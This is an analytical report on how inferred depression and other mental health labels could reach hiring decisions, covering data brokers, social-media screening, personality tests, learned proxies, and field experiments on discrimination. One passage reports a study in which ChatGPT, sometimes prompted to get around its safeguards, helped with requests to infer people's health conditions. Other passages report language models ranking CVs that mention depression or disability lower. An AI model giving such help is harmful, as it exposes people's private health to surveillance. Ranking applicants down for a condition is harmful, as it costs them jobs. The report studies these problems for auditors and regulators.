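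Broker 1 told Kim that she could use the data freely as long as she did not contact anyone in it. That condition may protect people from unwanted mail, but an employer could still check its applicants against the list without contacting anyone. Broker 7 banned resale, which would still let a buyer use the data internally.

### What Kim could not establish

The brokers were often vague about whether their data identified people. PBS's *Personal user data from mental health apps being sold, report finds* reported that many removed personal information. Others offered names, addresses, phone numbers and emails. Broker 1 said it grouped its data by household. Broker 2 said it had fully identified patient data but could not share it because of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and offered to aggregate it instead. Kim often describes the records for sale as "aggregated" even when they were priced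 per record, so it is unclear whether a buyer would have received one row per person.

The researchers also never bought the data, though they often received free samples, according to *Data Brokers Selling Sensitive Mental Health Data, Research Finds*, a summary of NBC News reporting. They therefore did not check whether the people on a list of "Consumers with Clinical Depression" were depressed, or whether the brokers would have delivered what they promised.

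The brokers' own accuracy figures are little help in judging how many of the people they label have the condition. Broker 4 claimed 95% accuracy for postal data, but this apparently describes how often an address is right. Broker 7 said that its "ailment predictions" were 77% to 85% accurate when compared with data from drug companies, but it did not give the sensitivity, specificity and base rate needed to work out how many of its labels were correct.

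### Evidence since 2021

Later evidence comes mostly from regulators. California's privacy agency, now known as CalPrivacy, fined a Texas broker, Datamasters, $45,000 for selling sensitive health information without registering in the state. The Record reported that the company had bought and resold the names, postal addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions for advertising. The agency also required Datamasters to stop selling such lists of Californians (CalPrivacy, 2026). Malwarebytes' *Data broker fined after selling Alzheimer’s patient info* gives the size of several lists, including 133,142 people with addictions and 435,245 postal addresses for Alzheimer's patients.

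The case shows that a broker did sell named people's details by medical condition, which Kim's study had left in doubt. It does not show how the original source learned of the conditions. Addiction is also a different condition from depression, anxiety and ADHD, although the method of sale would be the same.

*Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026) reports that the FTC barred a company from selling location data it had collected from phones when people visited places such as hospitals and abortion clinics. The company had gathered data from hundreds of millions of Americans' devices, and little prevents other companies from doing the same. A phone's presence at a psychiatric clinic doesn't show that its owner has a mental health condition, since the owner could be a patient's relative or work there.

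California's register listed more than 500 data brokers in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026), and about 110 of them said they collected precise locations. Buyers included AI companies, foreign entities and the Trump administration.

### The Acxiom files

The most detailed recent evidence comes from people who asked data brokers for their own files. New laws in several states let residents find out what brokers hold on them, and the laws in Minnesota and Oregon also let them find out which companies bought it. Consumer Reports encouraged people to use these rights and collected more than 100 of their files. It shared the files with reporters, who concentrated on Acxiom, an Arkansas broker that says it has profiles of about 95% of American adults.

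The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) found that Acxiom made predictions about people in more than 3,000 categories. Many were scores from 0 to 100, such as how likely someone was to shop at Nike or own a particular car. Others were health estimates, such as people's alcohol use and body mass index, whether they would get a mammogram and whether they could pay their medical bills. The Markup's companion article adds that brokers infer how well people sleep without seeing their medical records, and sell such inferences to drug companies, healthcare firms and insurers.

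None of these examples is a psychiatric diagnosis, though they are only a few of the 3,000 categories. Sleep and alcohol use come closest, since sleep problems can be a symptom of depression and heavy drinking can accompany it. Acxiom says in its *U.S. Data Product Privacy Notices*, effective June 2026, that its marketing products contain nothing that identifies or reveals a person's past, present or future mental health condition. It also says that it does not profile people for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which would normally include hiring.

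Both statements could be true even if the files contain useful proxies for mental illness. A sleep score or an alcohol score doesn't reveal depression by itself, and neither do most of the signals that depression models use. An auditor who asks a broker only whether it sells mental health data may get an honest "no," so it would be better to ask for the full list of categories and look for traits that correlate with mental illness.

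The files also contain many mistakes. Tracey Reed, a nonprofit worker in Oregon, received a 58-page file and said much of it was wrong. Another person's report gave six different ages. Few people look for such errors. Acxiom reported that Californians made 329 requests to see their data in 2025, and that it fulfilled 184 of them. Californians also made seven requests to correct their data and more than 127,000 requests to opt out that year.

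More than 100 companies had bought data about the people in these files. The buyers included GEICO, State Farm, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, General Motors and Janssen Pharmaceuticals. These are large employers, so many job applicants will have applied to one of them. But a purchase does not show who used the data or for what. A bank's marketing department, for example, can buy a file that its recruiters never see.

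### Sales to employers

Kim's study, The Markup's investigations and the enforcement cases don't document any sale of an inferred mental health label to an employer for use in hiring. The documented buyers mostly wanted to advertise, and the closest evidence of sales to employers is indirect.

Kim noted that some brokers' privacy policies seemed to let them use personal data for purposes such as providing information to employers. These policies also covered visitors to the brokers' websites, and Kim did not find that any broker had given an employer mental health data.

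Some sellers forbid customers to use their data in hiring. In an older article carried by Consumer Watchdog, an Acxiom representative said the company's contracts did not allow customers to use its marketing data for "any kind of eligibility decision." In the same article, Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum said the law barred employers from making decisions with marketing data. But a contract is only a partial safeguard, because a broker that does not check how customers use the data may never learn that one has broken the contract.

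The lack of documented sales is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because none of the investigations was designed to find them. Kim approached brokers as a researcher, so she did not learn how they would have answered a recruiter. The Xandr file listed only suppliers, and the Acxiom files listed buyers but not which of their departments used the data. An applicant rejected because of a purchased label would probably not know about it, and so would have no reason to complain.

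An employer might also find a list impractical. Even if all 435,780 records in the largest order Kim priced belonged to different adults with depression, they would cover only about 2% of the 19.7 million adults who have a major depressive episode in a year. If 74 of 1,000 applicants had had an episode in the past year, the list would be expected to include fewer than two of them. An employer would have to buy many lists and match them to applicants by name and address, and most applicants with depression would still not appear.

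Scores do not have this limitation. A broker with profiles of nearly all adults could calculate a likelihood of depression for almost every applicant, and Kim's inventory shows that brokers have offered such scores. Scores would be more useful than a list of known patients for ranking applicants, but would also mislabel many more healthy people. A regulator looking for sales to employers should therefore check scores as well as lists named after an illness, and ask which scores an employer or its hiring vendor buys, what data they come from and whether the contract allows their use in hiring.

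## How an inference enters a hiring decision

An employer can end up rejecting applicants over signs of depression without ever buying a broker's list. A screening firm may flag an applicant's posts, a personality test may include questions about her moods, or ranking software may have learned to give lower scores to people with work histories like hers. A recruiter may read something about her mental health, but in some of these cases nobody at the company does.

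### Bought data and wellness programmes

An employer could match a broker's list or score to its applicants, but nobody has documented this. The closest known practice involves current employees.

Many large American employers pay for their workers' health care, so they have a financial reason to predict who will need it. Wellness firms sell them these predictions. In 2016, The Wall Street Journal's *Bosses Harness Big Data to Predict Which Workers Might Get Sick* reported that some of these firms, such as Welltok and GNS Healthcare, also bought data from brokers to link people's consumer behaviour to their health needs. Employers usually paid several dollars a month per employee.

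The best-documented case is Castlight Health, whose customers included Walmart and Time Warner. Castlight scanned insurance claims for women who had stopped filling birth-control prescriptions, and its own app for fertility-related searches. According to CBS News' *The "big data" app that predicts employees' health*, it combined the prescription data with a woman's age, then sent her messages about finding an obstetrician. Alka Tandon, a Castlight product manager, told Zarya (2016, *Employers Are Quietly Using Big Data to Track Employee Pregnancies*) that the company could also tell who was at risk of diabetes and who might need back surgery. None of the examples in these reports concerned depression or anxiety.

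Castlight knew which employees its software had picked out, but it told employers only how many were in each group. Tandon said that a customer might learn that 200 employees were considering surgery but "can't drill down and say it was Jane Smith." Castlight refused to report on any group smaller than 40. It collected data only on employees who had signed up for its service, but the sign-up's fine print let it share data with the employer.

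Nicolas Terry, a law professor at Indiana University, objected that "you might as well put employees' pictures on a bulletin board." His comparison seems too strong for a count of 40 in a workforce of thousands. The minimum would protect people less at a site with 50 workers, or if an employer could request counts for two overlapping groups and subtract one from the other. Neither Zarya nor CBS News reports whether Castlight allowed such requests.

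Another law professor, James Hodge of Arizona State University, raised an objection that matters more for applicants, because it applies even if the data names no one. In his hypothetical, an employer expects 15% of its female employees to become pregnant, but the figure in the data is 30%, so it might decide to hire fewer women. Screening out depression this way would be harder, since a recruiter can usually tell an applicant's sex but not whether she is depressed. The employer would need some visible stand-in, such as youth.

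The wellness industry has tried to predict mental illness too. Slides from a webinar by HERO (2017), a workplace health organisation, describe a model built to predict which people with no mental health claims for two years would make one in the third year, for a mood, anxiety or adjustment disorder. With health insurance data alone, the model identified 12 people and was "58% accurate." When its makers added a recent health questionnaire, it identified 45 and was "67% accurate." These accuracy figures mean little without a base rate. Employers' health questionnaires also often ask about stress and depression, so the model may have relied partly on what employees had already reported.

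That model needs a person's insurance claims and questionnaire answers, and an employer normally has neither for a job applicant. An employer could more realistically use a broker's score to assess applicants, though the score is less accurate than the model.

An applicant probably wouldn't notice that an employer had used an inference about her mental health, even in a state that lets her see which companies bought her data. An auditor is more likely to notice, because purchases leave invoices and someone has to load the data into the hiring system. If the employer uses a wellness vendor, the auditor should find out who receives individual results, how small a group the employer can ask about, and whether anyone with access to the results also makes hiring decisions.

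### Social-media screening

In this route, a person or software reads what the applicant has posted. This is common, though probably less so than people often suggest. The law firm Fisher Phillips says in *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates' Social Media* that roughly 70% of employers screen applicants' profiles, but that figure is old. Ferretly's *The most-quoted statistic about online conduct and hiring is nine years old* (2026) traces it to a survey from early 2017, and Security Magazine's *70 Percent Of Employers Check Candidates' Social Media Profiles* (2018) reported the same share from a CareerBuilder survey the following year. Ferretly, which sells screening, adds that nobody has run a major employer study on the subject since 2020.

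Other surveys give lower figures. Maurer (2016) reported in *HR Weeds Out Applicants Through Public Social Searches* that 43% of human resources professionals screened applicants online in 2015, up from 33% in 2013. In iprospectcheck's *The 2026 State of Screening Report* (2026), a survey of 1,500 American managers and company owners, 22.3% said their company used a formal provider and 12.1% said HR screened informally. Another 37.6% did not screen at all. Social media findings had changed a hiring decision at 24.2% of the companies. iprospectcheck is a screening company. Its survey is also weaker evidence about large employers, because 43.7% of respondents worked at firms with fewer than 50 people.

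Official policy may also not cover much of the screening that happens. Bchex's *Social Media Candidate Screening Survey Report*, an undated survey by another vendor, found that 70% of hiring decision-makers did informal reviews outside any company process. A manager who looks up an applicant on Instagram before an interview might not think of it as screening.

#### What the screening firms flag

Several firms list self-harm among what they look for. Ferretly's *Behavioral Attributes* defines 13 kinds of content that the company's machine-learning software can flag, mostly the likes of threats, prejudice and pictures of weapons. One of them is "Self-Harm," which covers an intent to hurt oneself and "mentions of suicide/suicidal behavior." Under that definition, the software could flag a post that mourns a friend who died by suicide or shares a helpline number. Background Runner's *Social Media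 Screening* advertises 14 categories, including self-harm. A third firm, in the SHRM Vendor Directory, promises to keep data about protected groups to a minimum but also lists self-harm as a risk area in its reports. It is hard to see how a report could do both, since a post about wanting to die is very close to health information.

Not every screening company lists self-harm as a standard category. Asurint, a background-check company, lists eight categories for the screening it offers with its partner Fama: harassment, intolerance, sex, violence, threats, crime, cannabis and other drugs. In Asurint's *Social Media Screening in Recruitment*, a speaker for the product says, "We're not scoring people," and explains that it flags posts that match criteria already in the employer's handbook. Ferretly similarly says that the decision stays with the employer.

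None of these firms lists depression or low mood as a category. But the sample report in Ferretly's *AI-Powered Social Media Screening* shows a "sentiment trend" for an imaginary candidate, next to a count of one self-harm post. Sentiment here normally means how positive or negative the wording is. Depression models also rely on negative language as one of their signs, so a recruiter who sees the trend falling since the spring might infer depression as such a model would, with no test of how often that inference is right. Ferretly also lets customers add up to 500 keywords. A regulator should therefore ask for an employer's actual settings, including the keyword list, because the software may look for more than the standard categories.

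Fisher Phillips describes tools that go further and rate traits such as adaptability, openness and teamwork from an applicant's posts. The firm warns that these tools can misinterpret sarcasm, slang and memes. The recruiter could see a low "adaptability" rating without the posts it came from, which would make it harder to question than a flagged post.

#### What recruiters look for

The best evidence on how employers use what they find online comes from interviews with 61 human resources professionals, in a study led by the sociologist Steve McDonald. According to NC State's *Study Highlights Pitfalls Associated With 'Cybervetting' Job Candidates*, they rarely looked for anything related to the job. They mostly judged moral character, and they cared about how applicants presented themselves as well as what they did. One said his organisation didn't object to employees drinking but didn't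 want to see photos of alcohol in their feeds.

Interviewees also preferred profiles that suggested an "active" or "energetic" life, which the researchers say could disadvantage older and disabled applicants. Depression could count against an applicant in the same way, since the depressed Twitter users in De Choudhury's study posted less than their peers and wrote more about themselves. A recruiter who rejected such a profile as a poor "fit" would be responding to symptoms without thinking about illness. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because the researchers asked interviewees about their habits and did not track applicants. Some interviewees avoided looking at applicants' profiles because they were worried about bias.

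#### Asking a chatbot

A recruiter could also ask a chatbot about someone's posts instead of using a screening firm. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) gave ChatGPT 110 surveillance-related requests, some in plain language and some worded to get around its safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 66.4% of them. Sixteen of the requests concerned inferring sensitive traits, such as health conditions, from public or passively collected data, and ChatGPT gave substantive help with 11 of those (68.8%).

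These rates describe Hussain's own list of requests and would differ for another list. Each request went to the free version of ChatGPT once, between March and May 2026. The study measured whether the chatbot helped, not whether its methods would identify anyone's illness correctly, and it offers no evidence that recruiters make such requests. It does suggest that a regulator can't count on chatbots to refuse them.

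#### What the applicant would see

A formal check is the easiest for an applicant to discover. If an outside firm supplies a report, US law may require the employer to tell the applicant beforehand, get her written permission, and give her a copy before rejecting her over it. She could then see a self-harm flag and explain the post that led to it. In practice, she may not get that chance. Only 40.4% of the companies in the iprospectcheck survey had a documented process for rejecting someone over a background check, and 43.7% of respondents weren't sure whether theirs had one.

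An informal search usually produces no report or notice, so the applicant might learn of it only if an interviewer mentioned something she had posted.

### Tests that resemble clinical assessments

An employer can also get its information by asking the applicant. Personality tests for hiring often measure "emotional stability" by having applicants rate statements about worry, stress or mood changes as true or false of themselves. Clinicians ask about some of the same things.

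The best-known case is Kyle Behm's, which Cathy O'Neil describes in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Behm, an American student, had left Vanderbilt University to get treatment for bipolar disorder. About a year and a half later, when he was well enough to study again, he applied for a minimum-wage job at a Kroger supermarket. A friend who worked there had recommended him, but he didn't get an interview. The friend told him that the personality test in the online application had "red-lighted" him.

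The test came from Kronos, a company that makes software for managing workers. Behm told his father that its questions were much like those of a personality test he had taken in hospital. That test measured five traits, including neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Other employers he applied to used similar tests and also turned him down. His father, a lawyer, later challenged seven companies over the practice.

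Behm's case is unusual because he knew both his diagnosis and the reason for his rejection. But he learned the reason from a friend, and the story doesn't show which of his answers counted against him, so he might have failed on a trait unrelated to his illness. Companies that sell these tests generally reply that the tests measure normal personality and do not diagnose anyone. Even if that is true, a test can still screen out many people with a diagnosis, because the traits and the illnesses are closely related.

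The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has since challenged two other vendors. In 2024 it complained to the FTC about one of them, Aon, which sells a personality test called ADEPT-15 and a cognitive test called gridChallenge. According to the ACLU's *In re Aon Consulting* (2024), the group had already filed discrimination charges against Aon and an employer on behalf of an autistic applicant with mental health disabilities, who encountered the tests when applying for a job. The ACLU argued that the personality traits in Aon's tools overlap with the diagnostic criteria for autism, Law360 reported. Aon told Legal Dive that its tools are intended to be fair to everyone.

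The second complaint, which ACLU (2026) announced on October 6, concerns Emotify, a test that Criteria Corporation sells as a measure of emotional intelligence. Applicants look at pictures of faces and match the expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and related neurodevelopmental conditions, and so may reveal a disability or screen out qualified people who have one. The ACLU has asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate. The announcement includes no reply from Criteria and no pass rates for autistic applicants.

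Anyone who takes the Emotify test can check its format. The ACLU alleges but has not yet proven that the test screens out autistic people. The complaint does not establish anything about depression, since difficulty reading faces is not one of depression's defining symptoms. The complaint is relevant here because the ACLU's argument would apply to any hiring test whose content is close to that of a clinical test, including a questionnaire about mood and worry.

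Applicants can notice this route more easily than the others because they see the questions. Someone who has been a patient may recognise them, as Behm did, and a psychologist can compare a hiring test with a clinical questionnaire. But applicants rarely learn their scores or the pass mark, so a lawyer would need the test's technical manual and the employer's settings to show that particular answers led to a rejection.

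### How software learns a proxy

The hiring software that Tufekci asked the executive about learns from records of past employees. Its makers choose an outcome to predict, such as whether people stayed for a year or how many days they missed, and the software searches the old applications for details that correlate with good results. If depression made some past employees leave or miss work, anything in an application that correlates with depression can count against the next applicant.

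#### A worked example with employment gaps

In this invented example, an employer has records of 1,000 past hires, 80 of whom had depression. Of those 80, 40% had a gap of several months on their CVs and 40% left within a year. Of the other 920, 15% had such a gap and 20% left within a year. Within each group, people with a gap were as likely to leave as people without one.

| | Gap on CV | No gap |
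|---|---|---|
| Hires with depression | 32 | 48 |
| Other hires | 138 | 782 |
| Left within a year | 40 | 176 |
| Share who left | 24% | 21% |

The software has no information about depression. In its data, people with gaps left slightly more often, so it marks gaps down. Gaps carry weight only because the data omits diagnoses; if diagnoses were included, gaps would add nothing to the prediction.

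If 1,000 new people apply, with the same mix, and the employer rejects everyone with a gap, it turns away 40% of the applicants with depression and 15% of the rest. Of the 170 people rejected, 138 do not have depression. Some of them will have been caring for a parent or looking for work when jobs were scarce.

The example also shows why the effect may be small or absent. The difference between 24% and 21% is smaller than the variation expected by chance in 1,000 records, so software trained on them might miss it, or even learn to favour gaps. With 100,000 records, the difference would be clear. The risk is therefore greater with very large employers and with vendors that pool data from many customers. A real model would also use many other factors, so a strong CV could easily outweigh the gap.

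#### "Emotional stability" as a proxy

Some features are much more closely linked to depression than a gap on a CV is. *Linking "Big" Personality Traits to Anxiety, Depressive, and Substance Use Disorders* (Kotov, Gamez and colleagues, 2010) combined 175 studies. On average, people with major depression scored 1.33 standard deviations higher on neuroticism, the reverse of emotional stability, than people without the disorder. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, that difference corresponds to an AUC of about 0.83, well above the 0.69 that Eichstaedt and colleagues got from Facebook posts.

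So an ordinary personality score may indicate depression better than a model built to detect it. Suppose an employer sets its pass mark for emotional stability so that 20% of applicants without depression fail. On the same assumption about the curves, about 69% of applicants with depression would fail. If 80 of 1,000 applicants had depression, about 55 of them would fail, along with 184 of the other 920.

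The gap between the groups is probably smaller in hiring. Applicants have a reason to present themselves as calm, and many of the studies compared patients with healthy volunteers, two groups that differ more than job seekers with and without depression would. If the gap were half as large, about 43% of the applicants with depression would fail, still twice the rate for everyone else. A stability score that software estimated from someone's posts would also be noisier than one from a questionnaire.

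Jeronimus, Kotov and colleagues (2016) reviewed 59 studies that followed a total of 443,313 people over time. The link between neuroticism and later mental disorders fell by about half once the researchers adjusted for symptoms and psychiatric history at the start. A high neuroticism score therefore partly reflects current or past distress. The remaining link hardly weakened over the years. An employer that selects for emotional stability is to some extent rejecting people who are ill, have recovered, or may never become ill.

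Selecting for conscientiousness could have a similar effect. Employers value this trait because conscientious people tend to do their jobs better, but Kotov and colleagues found that people with depressive, anxiety or substance use disorders scored about one standard deviation lower on it. An auditor who checked only for tests of mood or stability would miss this.

#### Why nobody at the employer need know

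The recruiter sees a ranked list, while the vendor's engineers see hundreds of weights, perhaps including a small penalty for employment gaps that seems reasonable. Neither has any record of which applicants were depressed. An employer can compare the pass rates of men and women because it usually knows each applicant's sex, but it can't do this for an illness that it has no data on and in most cases isn't allowed to ask about. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Law360 that vendors tend to ignore their products' effects on disabled people, more than they do for race or sex. Some of that may be neglect, but even a careful vendor would struggle to detect the effects on people with a hidden condition.

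The software's mistakes can also reinforce themselves. If it wrongly rates applicants with gaps in their work history as poor candidates, few of them will be hired and show that they can do the job. The next version will then learn from a workforce that includes even fewer people with gaps.

Removing one suspicious feature, such as an employment gap, may not help, because the software may then give more weight to short jobs or to a degree that took six years. Amazon had this problem with sex discrimination. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in 2018 that an experimental hiring model, trained on ten years of CVs mostly from men, had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's." Engineers made the model neutral to that word but couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon abandoned the project and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

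Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which penalized résumés containing the word "women's", is the best-documented example of a learned proxy in hiring. Its engineers had the advantage of being able to see that word in the résumés. Nobody has published a comparable case for depression. Derek Mobley, who has anxiety and depression, alleges in a lawsuit against the software company Workday that its screening tools discriminate, but his allegation does not show what the tools have learned.

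Only some employers use software that could have this problem. In the iprospectcheck survey, 31.6% of companies used AI somewhere in hiring and 15.8% used it to review CVs. Some of that software will only check CVs against a job description and won't have learned from past employees.

An applicant has almost no way to notice a learned proxy, because a rejection caused by one looks like any other. An auditor can start by checking which outcome the software was trained to predict. Attendance is the most worrying choice because illness directly affects it, followed closely by whether employees stay in the job. Depression can also affect sales figures and supervisors' ratings, but less directly.

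### Which route has the strongest evidence

Social-media screening is the first route by which an inference can enter a hiring decision. Screening firms advertise that they flag posts about self-harm in reports for employers, and employers say that what they find changes their decisions. However, there is no documented case of someone being denied a job because of a self-harm flag or gloomy posts.

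Clinical-style tests are the second-best supported route, by a small margin. Behm's case includes a real applicant, a diagnosis and a rejection, and the link between personality scores and depression is among the best measured in this area. But his account of why he was rejected is second-hand, and the complaints about Aon and Emotify contain what the ACLU believes the tests do. If an agency or court had access to the scoring data, its findings could make this the best-supported route.

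Learned proxies rank third. Hiring software can in principle learn proxies for depression because of how it works, and Amazon's model shows that this can happen with sex, but the evidence for depression consists of arithmetic and plausible assumptions. Bought data ranks last. The sale of mental health labels is well documented, as is the use of health predictions about employees, but no one has shown that a recruiter used either on an applicant.

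These routes are ordered by how much is known about each, which depends partly on how easy it is to see. Screening firms publish their categories and test-takers can read the questions, but a hiring model that has learned to penalize employment gaps could affect far more applicants before anyone had reason to look for the penalty.

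## What employers do when they believe an applicant has a mental illness

A sign of mental illness harms an applicant only if the employer holds it against her. Few employers would admit to this, so researchers use correspondence experiments. They apply for real vacancies as invented applicants who are equally qualified but differ in one fact. In studies of mental illness, that fact is usually a past mental illness, given as the reason for a gap in employment. The researchers then compare callbacks (invitations to interview or, in some studies, any sign of interest). A difference too large to be chance is strong evidence of discrimination, because the researchers wrote everything the employers saw.

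### Experiments with matched applications

In *Job applicants with a history of mental illness suffer*, Hipes describes an American experiment that he and three colleagues published in 2016. Posing as a well-qualified man who had been out of work for six months, they applied for software jobs advertised on Craigslist. Some applications attributed the gap to a mental illness, and others to a physical injury. About 15% of the applications that mentioned mental illness got a callback, compared with about 22% of those that mentioned an injury. The type of job made no difference, although the researchers had expected employers to mind the mental illness less if he would work mostly from home and seldom meet them.

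Bjørnshagen (2021), in *The mark of mental health problems*, sent 1,398 applications in pairs to 699 employers in Norway. One of the two young applicants in each pair mentioned mental health problems to explain a past break in employment. That applicant was about 27% less likely than the other to be invited to an interview and about 22% less likely to get any positive reply.

*First Depressed, Then Discriminated Against?* (Baert, De Visschere and colleagues, 2014) found no overall penalty for mentioning past depression in Belgium. The researchers sent pairs of applications to 304 vacancies, and both applicants had been unemployed for a year. One attributed this to a severe depression from which he or she had completely recovered, and the other gave no reason. Employers invited both applicants in 24 cases, only the one who mentioned depression in 16, and only the other in 16.

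This experiment can't quite rule out a penalty as large as the Norwegian one. Employers invited each kind of applicant for about 13% of the vacancies. The margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 percentage points, which is about how large such a penalty would be.

The same team ran a second experiment in 2015, with three applicants for each of 288 vacancies. Baert, De Visschere and colleagues (2016) reported that applicants who disclosed a year of depression were about 34% less likely to get an interview than applicants who had just become unemployed, but did not do significantly worse than applicants with a year of unexplained unemployment. The penalties for depression and for unexplained unemployment both appeared mainly among male applicants. In the first experiment, men who mentioned depression had done slightly better than men who gave no reason, so the gender differences may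 be due to chance.

*The Disability Employment Puzzle* (Ameri, Schur and colleagues, 2015) tested how employers respond to applicants who disclose Asperger's syndrome, which clinicians now diagnose as autism. The researchers answered 6,016 advertisements for accountants. A third of the cover letters disclosed Asperger's, a third disclosed a spinal cord injury, and a third mentioned no disability. The researchers chose these two conditions because neither should make someone a worse accountant. Applicants who disclosed a disability received 26% fewer expressions of interest than those who didn't, with little difference between the two conditions. The gap was concentrated among experienced applicants and among private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which the Americans with Disabilities Act does not cover.

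### Why the results differ

*Disability discrimination in hiring* (Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe, 2025) reviewed 69 studies published between 1972 and January 2025. One of them, a Hong Kong experiment from 2003, found a much larger gap, with 13% of formerly depressed applicants getting a callback, compared with 36% of applicants without a disability. The table shows the results on a common scale.

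| Experiment | Condition disclosed | Compared with | Reduction in callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2003 | Past depression | No disability | 64% |
| Belgium, second experiment | Past depression | Recent unemployment | 34% |
| Belgium, both experiments | Past depression | A year of unexplained unemployment | No significant difference |
| US, software jobs | Past mental illness | Past physical injury | 32% |
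| Norway | Past mental health problems | No mention of mental health | 27% |
| US, accounting jobs | Asperger's syndrome or spinal cord injury | No disability | 26% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Employers already dislike a year of unexplained unemployment, so explaining it by depression may do an applicant little further harm. But the same applicant does much worse than someone who has just left a job. An employer can therefore penalise the consequences of depression without knowing about the illness, and so can hiring software that marks down gaps on a CV.

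The wording varied too. Applicants in the first Belgian experiment called their depression severe but said they had recovered, which might worry some employers and reassure others. The experiments also took place in different countries and years, for different jobs. Relative percentages can also exaggerate the difference in outcomes. Schwitter and colleagues note that the gaps in the Norwegian and second Belgian experiments were both below ten percentage points.

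The review lists only three field experiments on depression, one of which tested a language model instead of employers, and none on anxiety or ADHD. Anxiety and ADHD each appear in a single study where people judged hypothetical applicants. Most studies that compared mental conditions with physical ones found that applicants with mental conditions fared worse, but the review cites a separate meta-analysis in which the penalty was around 40% for both.

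### A post about anxiety and depression

In the correspondence experiments, applicants tell the employer about their condition. Jenna McChesney and Lori Foster tested what happens when an evaluator comes across it online, which is closer to social-media screening. According to NC State's *Potential Employers View Job Candidates Differently If They Post Online*, they recruited 409 people with hiring experience and showed them a candidate's LinkedIn page. Half of the evaluators saw a version that included a post about the candidate's anxiety and depression. Half of each group also heard a recorded interview with the candidate.

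Evaluators who saw the post rated the candidate as less emotionally stable and less conscientious, but did not expect them to do the job any worse. The interview slightly improved the evaluators' view of the candidate's stability but did not change their view of the candidate's conscientiousness.

Evaluators may think less of an applicant's character but expect the same work from her. *Is it okay to disclose mental health struggles on LinkedIn?* (Reynolds, 2023) gives the wording of one question, which asked whether the applicant "would adequately complete assigned duties." Evaluators may have thought the candidate adequate and still have preferred someone else. The experiment can't show whether they did, because nobody had to choose between candidates or face the consequences of a choice. But employers often select for emotional stability and conscientiousness, so lower ratings on both could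 keep an applicant from being hired even if the employer thinks she could do the job.

### Language models as recruiters

Before a recruiter sees an application, software that ranks applicants may mark it down for mentioning depression. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, using the CV of a graduate student in computer science. They made a second version that was identical except for four added items connected with a disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. These additions made it the stronger CV.

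The researchers asked GPT-4 to rank the two versions of the CV for a research job, ten times for each disability. It put the version that mentioned depression first in two of the ten trials, and the one that mentioned autism first in none. (Schwitter and colleagues report that GPT-4 preferred the CV without depression in 90% of cases, but the paper's own table shows 80%.) In a separate test, extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower a CV's rank. GPT-4's explanations included a warning that a focus on diversity and "personal challenges" might detract from the technical side of the job.

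Glazko and colleagues then instructed a customised version of GPT-4 to avoid bias against disabled people. It ranked the CV that mentioned deafness first in nine of ten trials, up from one. The CV that mentioned depression still came first in only two. A vendor that says it has instructed its model to be fair should therefore show results for each condition. The experiment used one CV, one job and ten trials per condition, so it can't show how large the bias would be elsewhere.

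Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) ran a much larger test on five models in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*. The models chose among three candidates who were identical except that one answered "yes" to a disability question, one answered "no," and one declined to answer. The question's definition of disability listed depression, anxiety and ADHD among many other conditions. All five models most often chose the candidate who answered "no," so a candidate who declined to answer to keep a condition private would have been at a disadvantage.

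The size of that effect is hard to interpret because the models had to choose one of three equally qualified candidates, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every case. With real applicants, differences in experience might outweigh that preference. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that when a test forces a model to choose between two candidates, the answer format and the order of the candidates can create a large false gap. Kamruzzaman and Kim randomised the order, which deals with only part of the problem.

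*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,820 conversations that six models wrote between hiring managers discussing candidates, some of whom were autistic, were blind or had cerebral palsy. Nearly all the conversations about disabled candidates contained at least one kind of harmful wording, such as doubts about their independence. The models were more likely to credit autistic candidates with extraordinary abilities. The study measured what the models wrote and does not show whom they would have hired.

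The models that companies use now may behave differently from GPT-4. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares 14 models and finds that GPT-3.5 favoured men, while models released since 2024 favoured women or neither sex. Bias against applicants with depression could have changed as much since the GPT-4 test, in either direction. Recent audits do not show whether it has. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models 29,808 versions of realistic CVs, but varied only signs of gender and race.

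Asking a model for its opinion can't replace such a test. All ten models in *BiasLab* (2026) agreed that people with employment gaps perform as well as others, but a model can agree with that and still rank a CV with a gap lower.

### Disclosed and inferred conditions

In all these experiments, the applicant disclosed the condition. None gave employers a depression score or any other label inferred from behavioural data. The results therefore show that employers often treat a disclosed mental illness as a disadvantage, but not how they would respond to an inferred one.

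Employers might respond more harshly to a score that suggests a mental illness than to an applicant's own disclosure. An applicant who discloses can say that she has recovered, whereas a score comes with no explanation and may suggest that she is ill now. An employer who rejects her after reading about her illness in her cover letter also knows that she could complain, while one who uses a hidden score has less reason to worry about a complaint.

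But employers might also respond less harshly to an inferred score than to a disclosed illness. A recruiter may distrust the score, or not understand that "low stability" has anything to do with depression. Some employers may also have reacted to the act of disclosure, perhaps because they thought it unwise to mention an illness in an application, and an inferred label would not provoke that reaction. To find out, researchers would have to show recruiters equally qualified applicants with different scores.

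Callbacks also cover only the first stage of hiring. An employer could invite everyone to interview and then reject an applicant because of an illness when making offers.

### The employers' case

Baert and colleagues list fears of lower productivity and sick leave among the possible reasons employers discriminate over mental health, along with a dislike of working with people who have been ill. The fears have some basis, since most people with depressive symptoms report that their symptoms make work, home or social life harder. A small firm may struggle to cover a long absence, and colleagues have to do the extra work.

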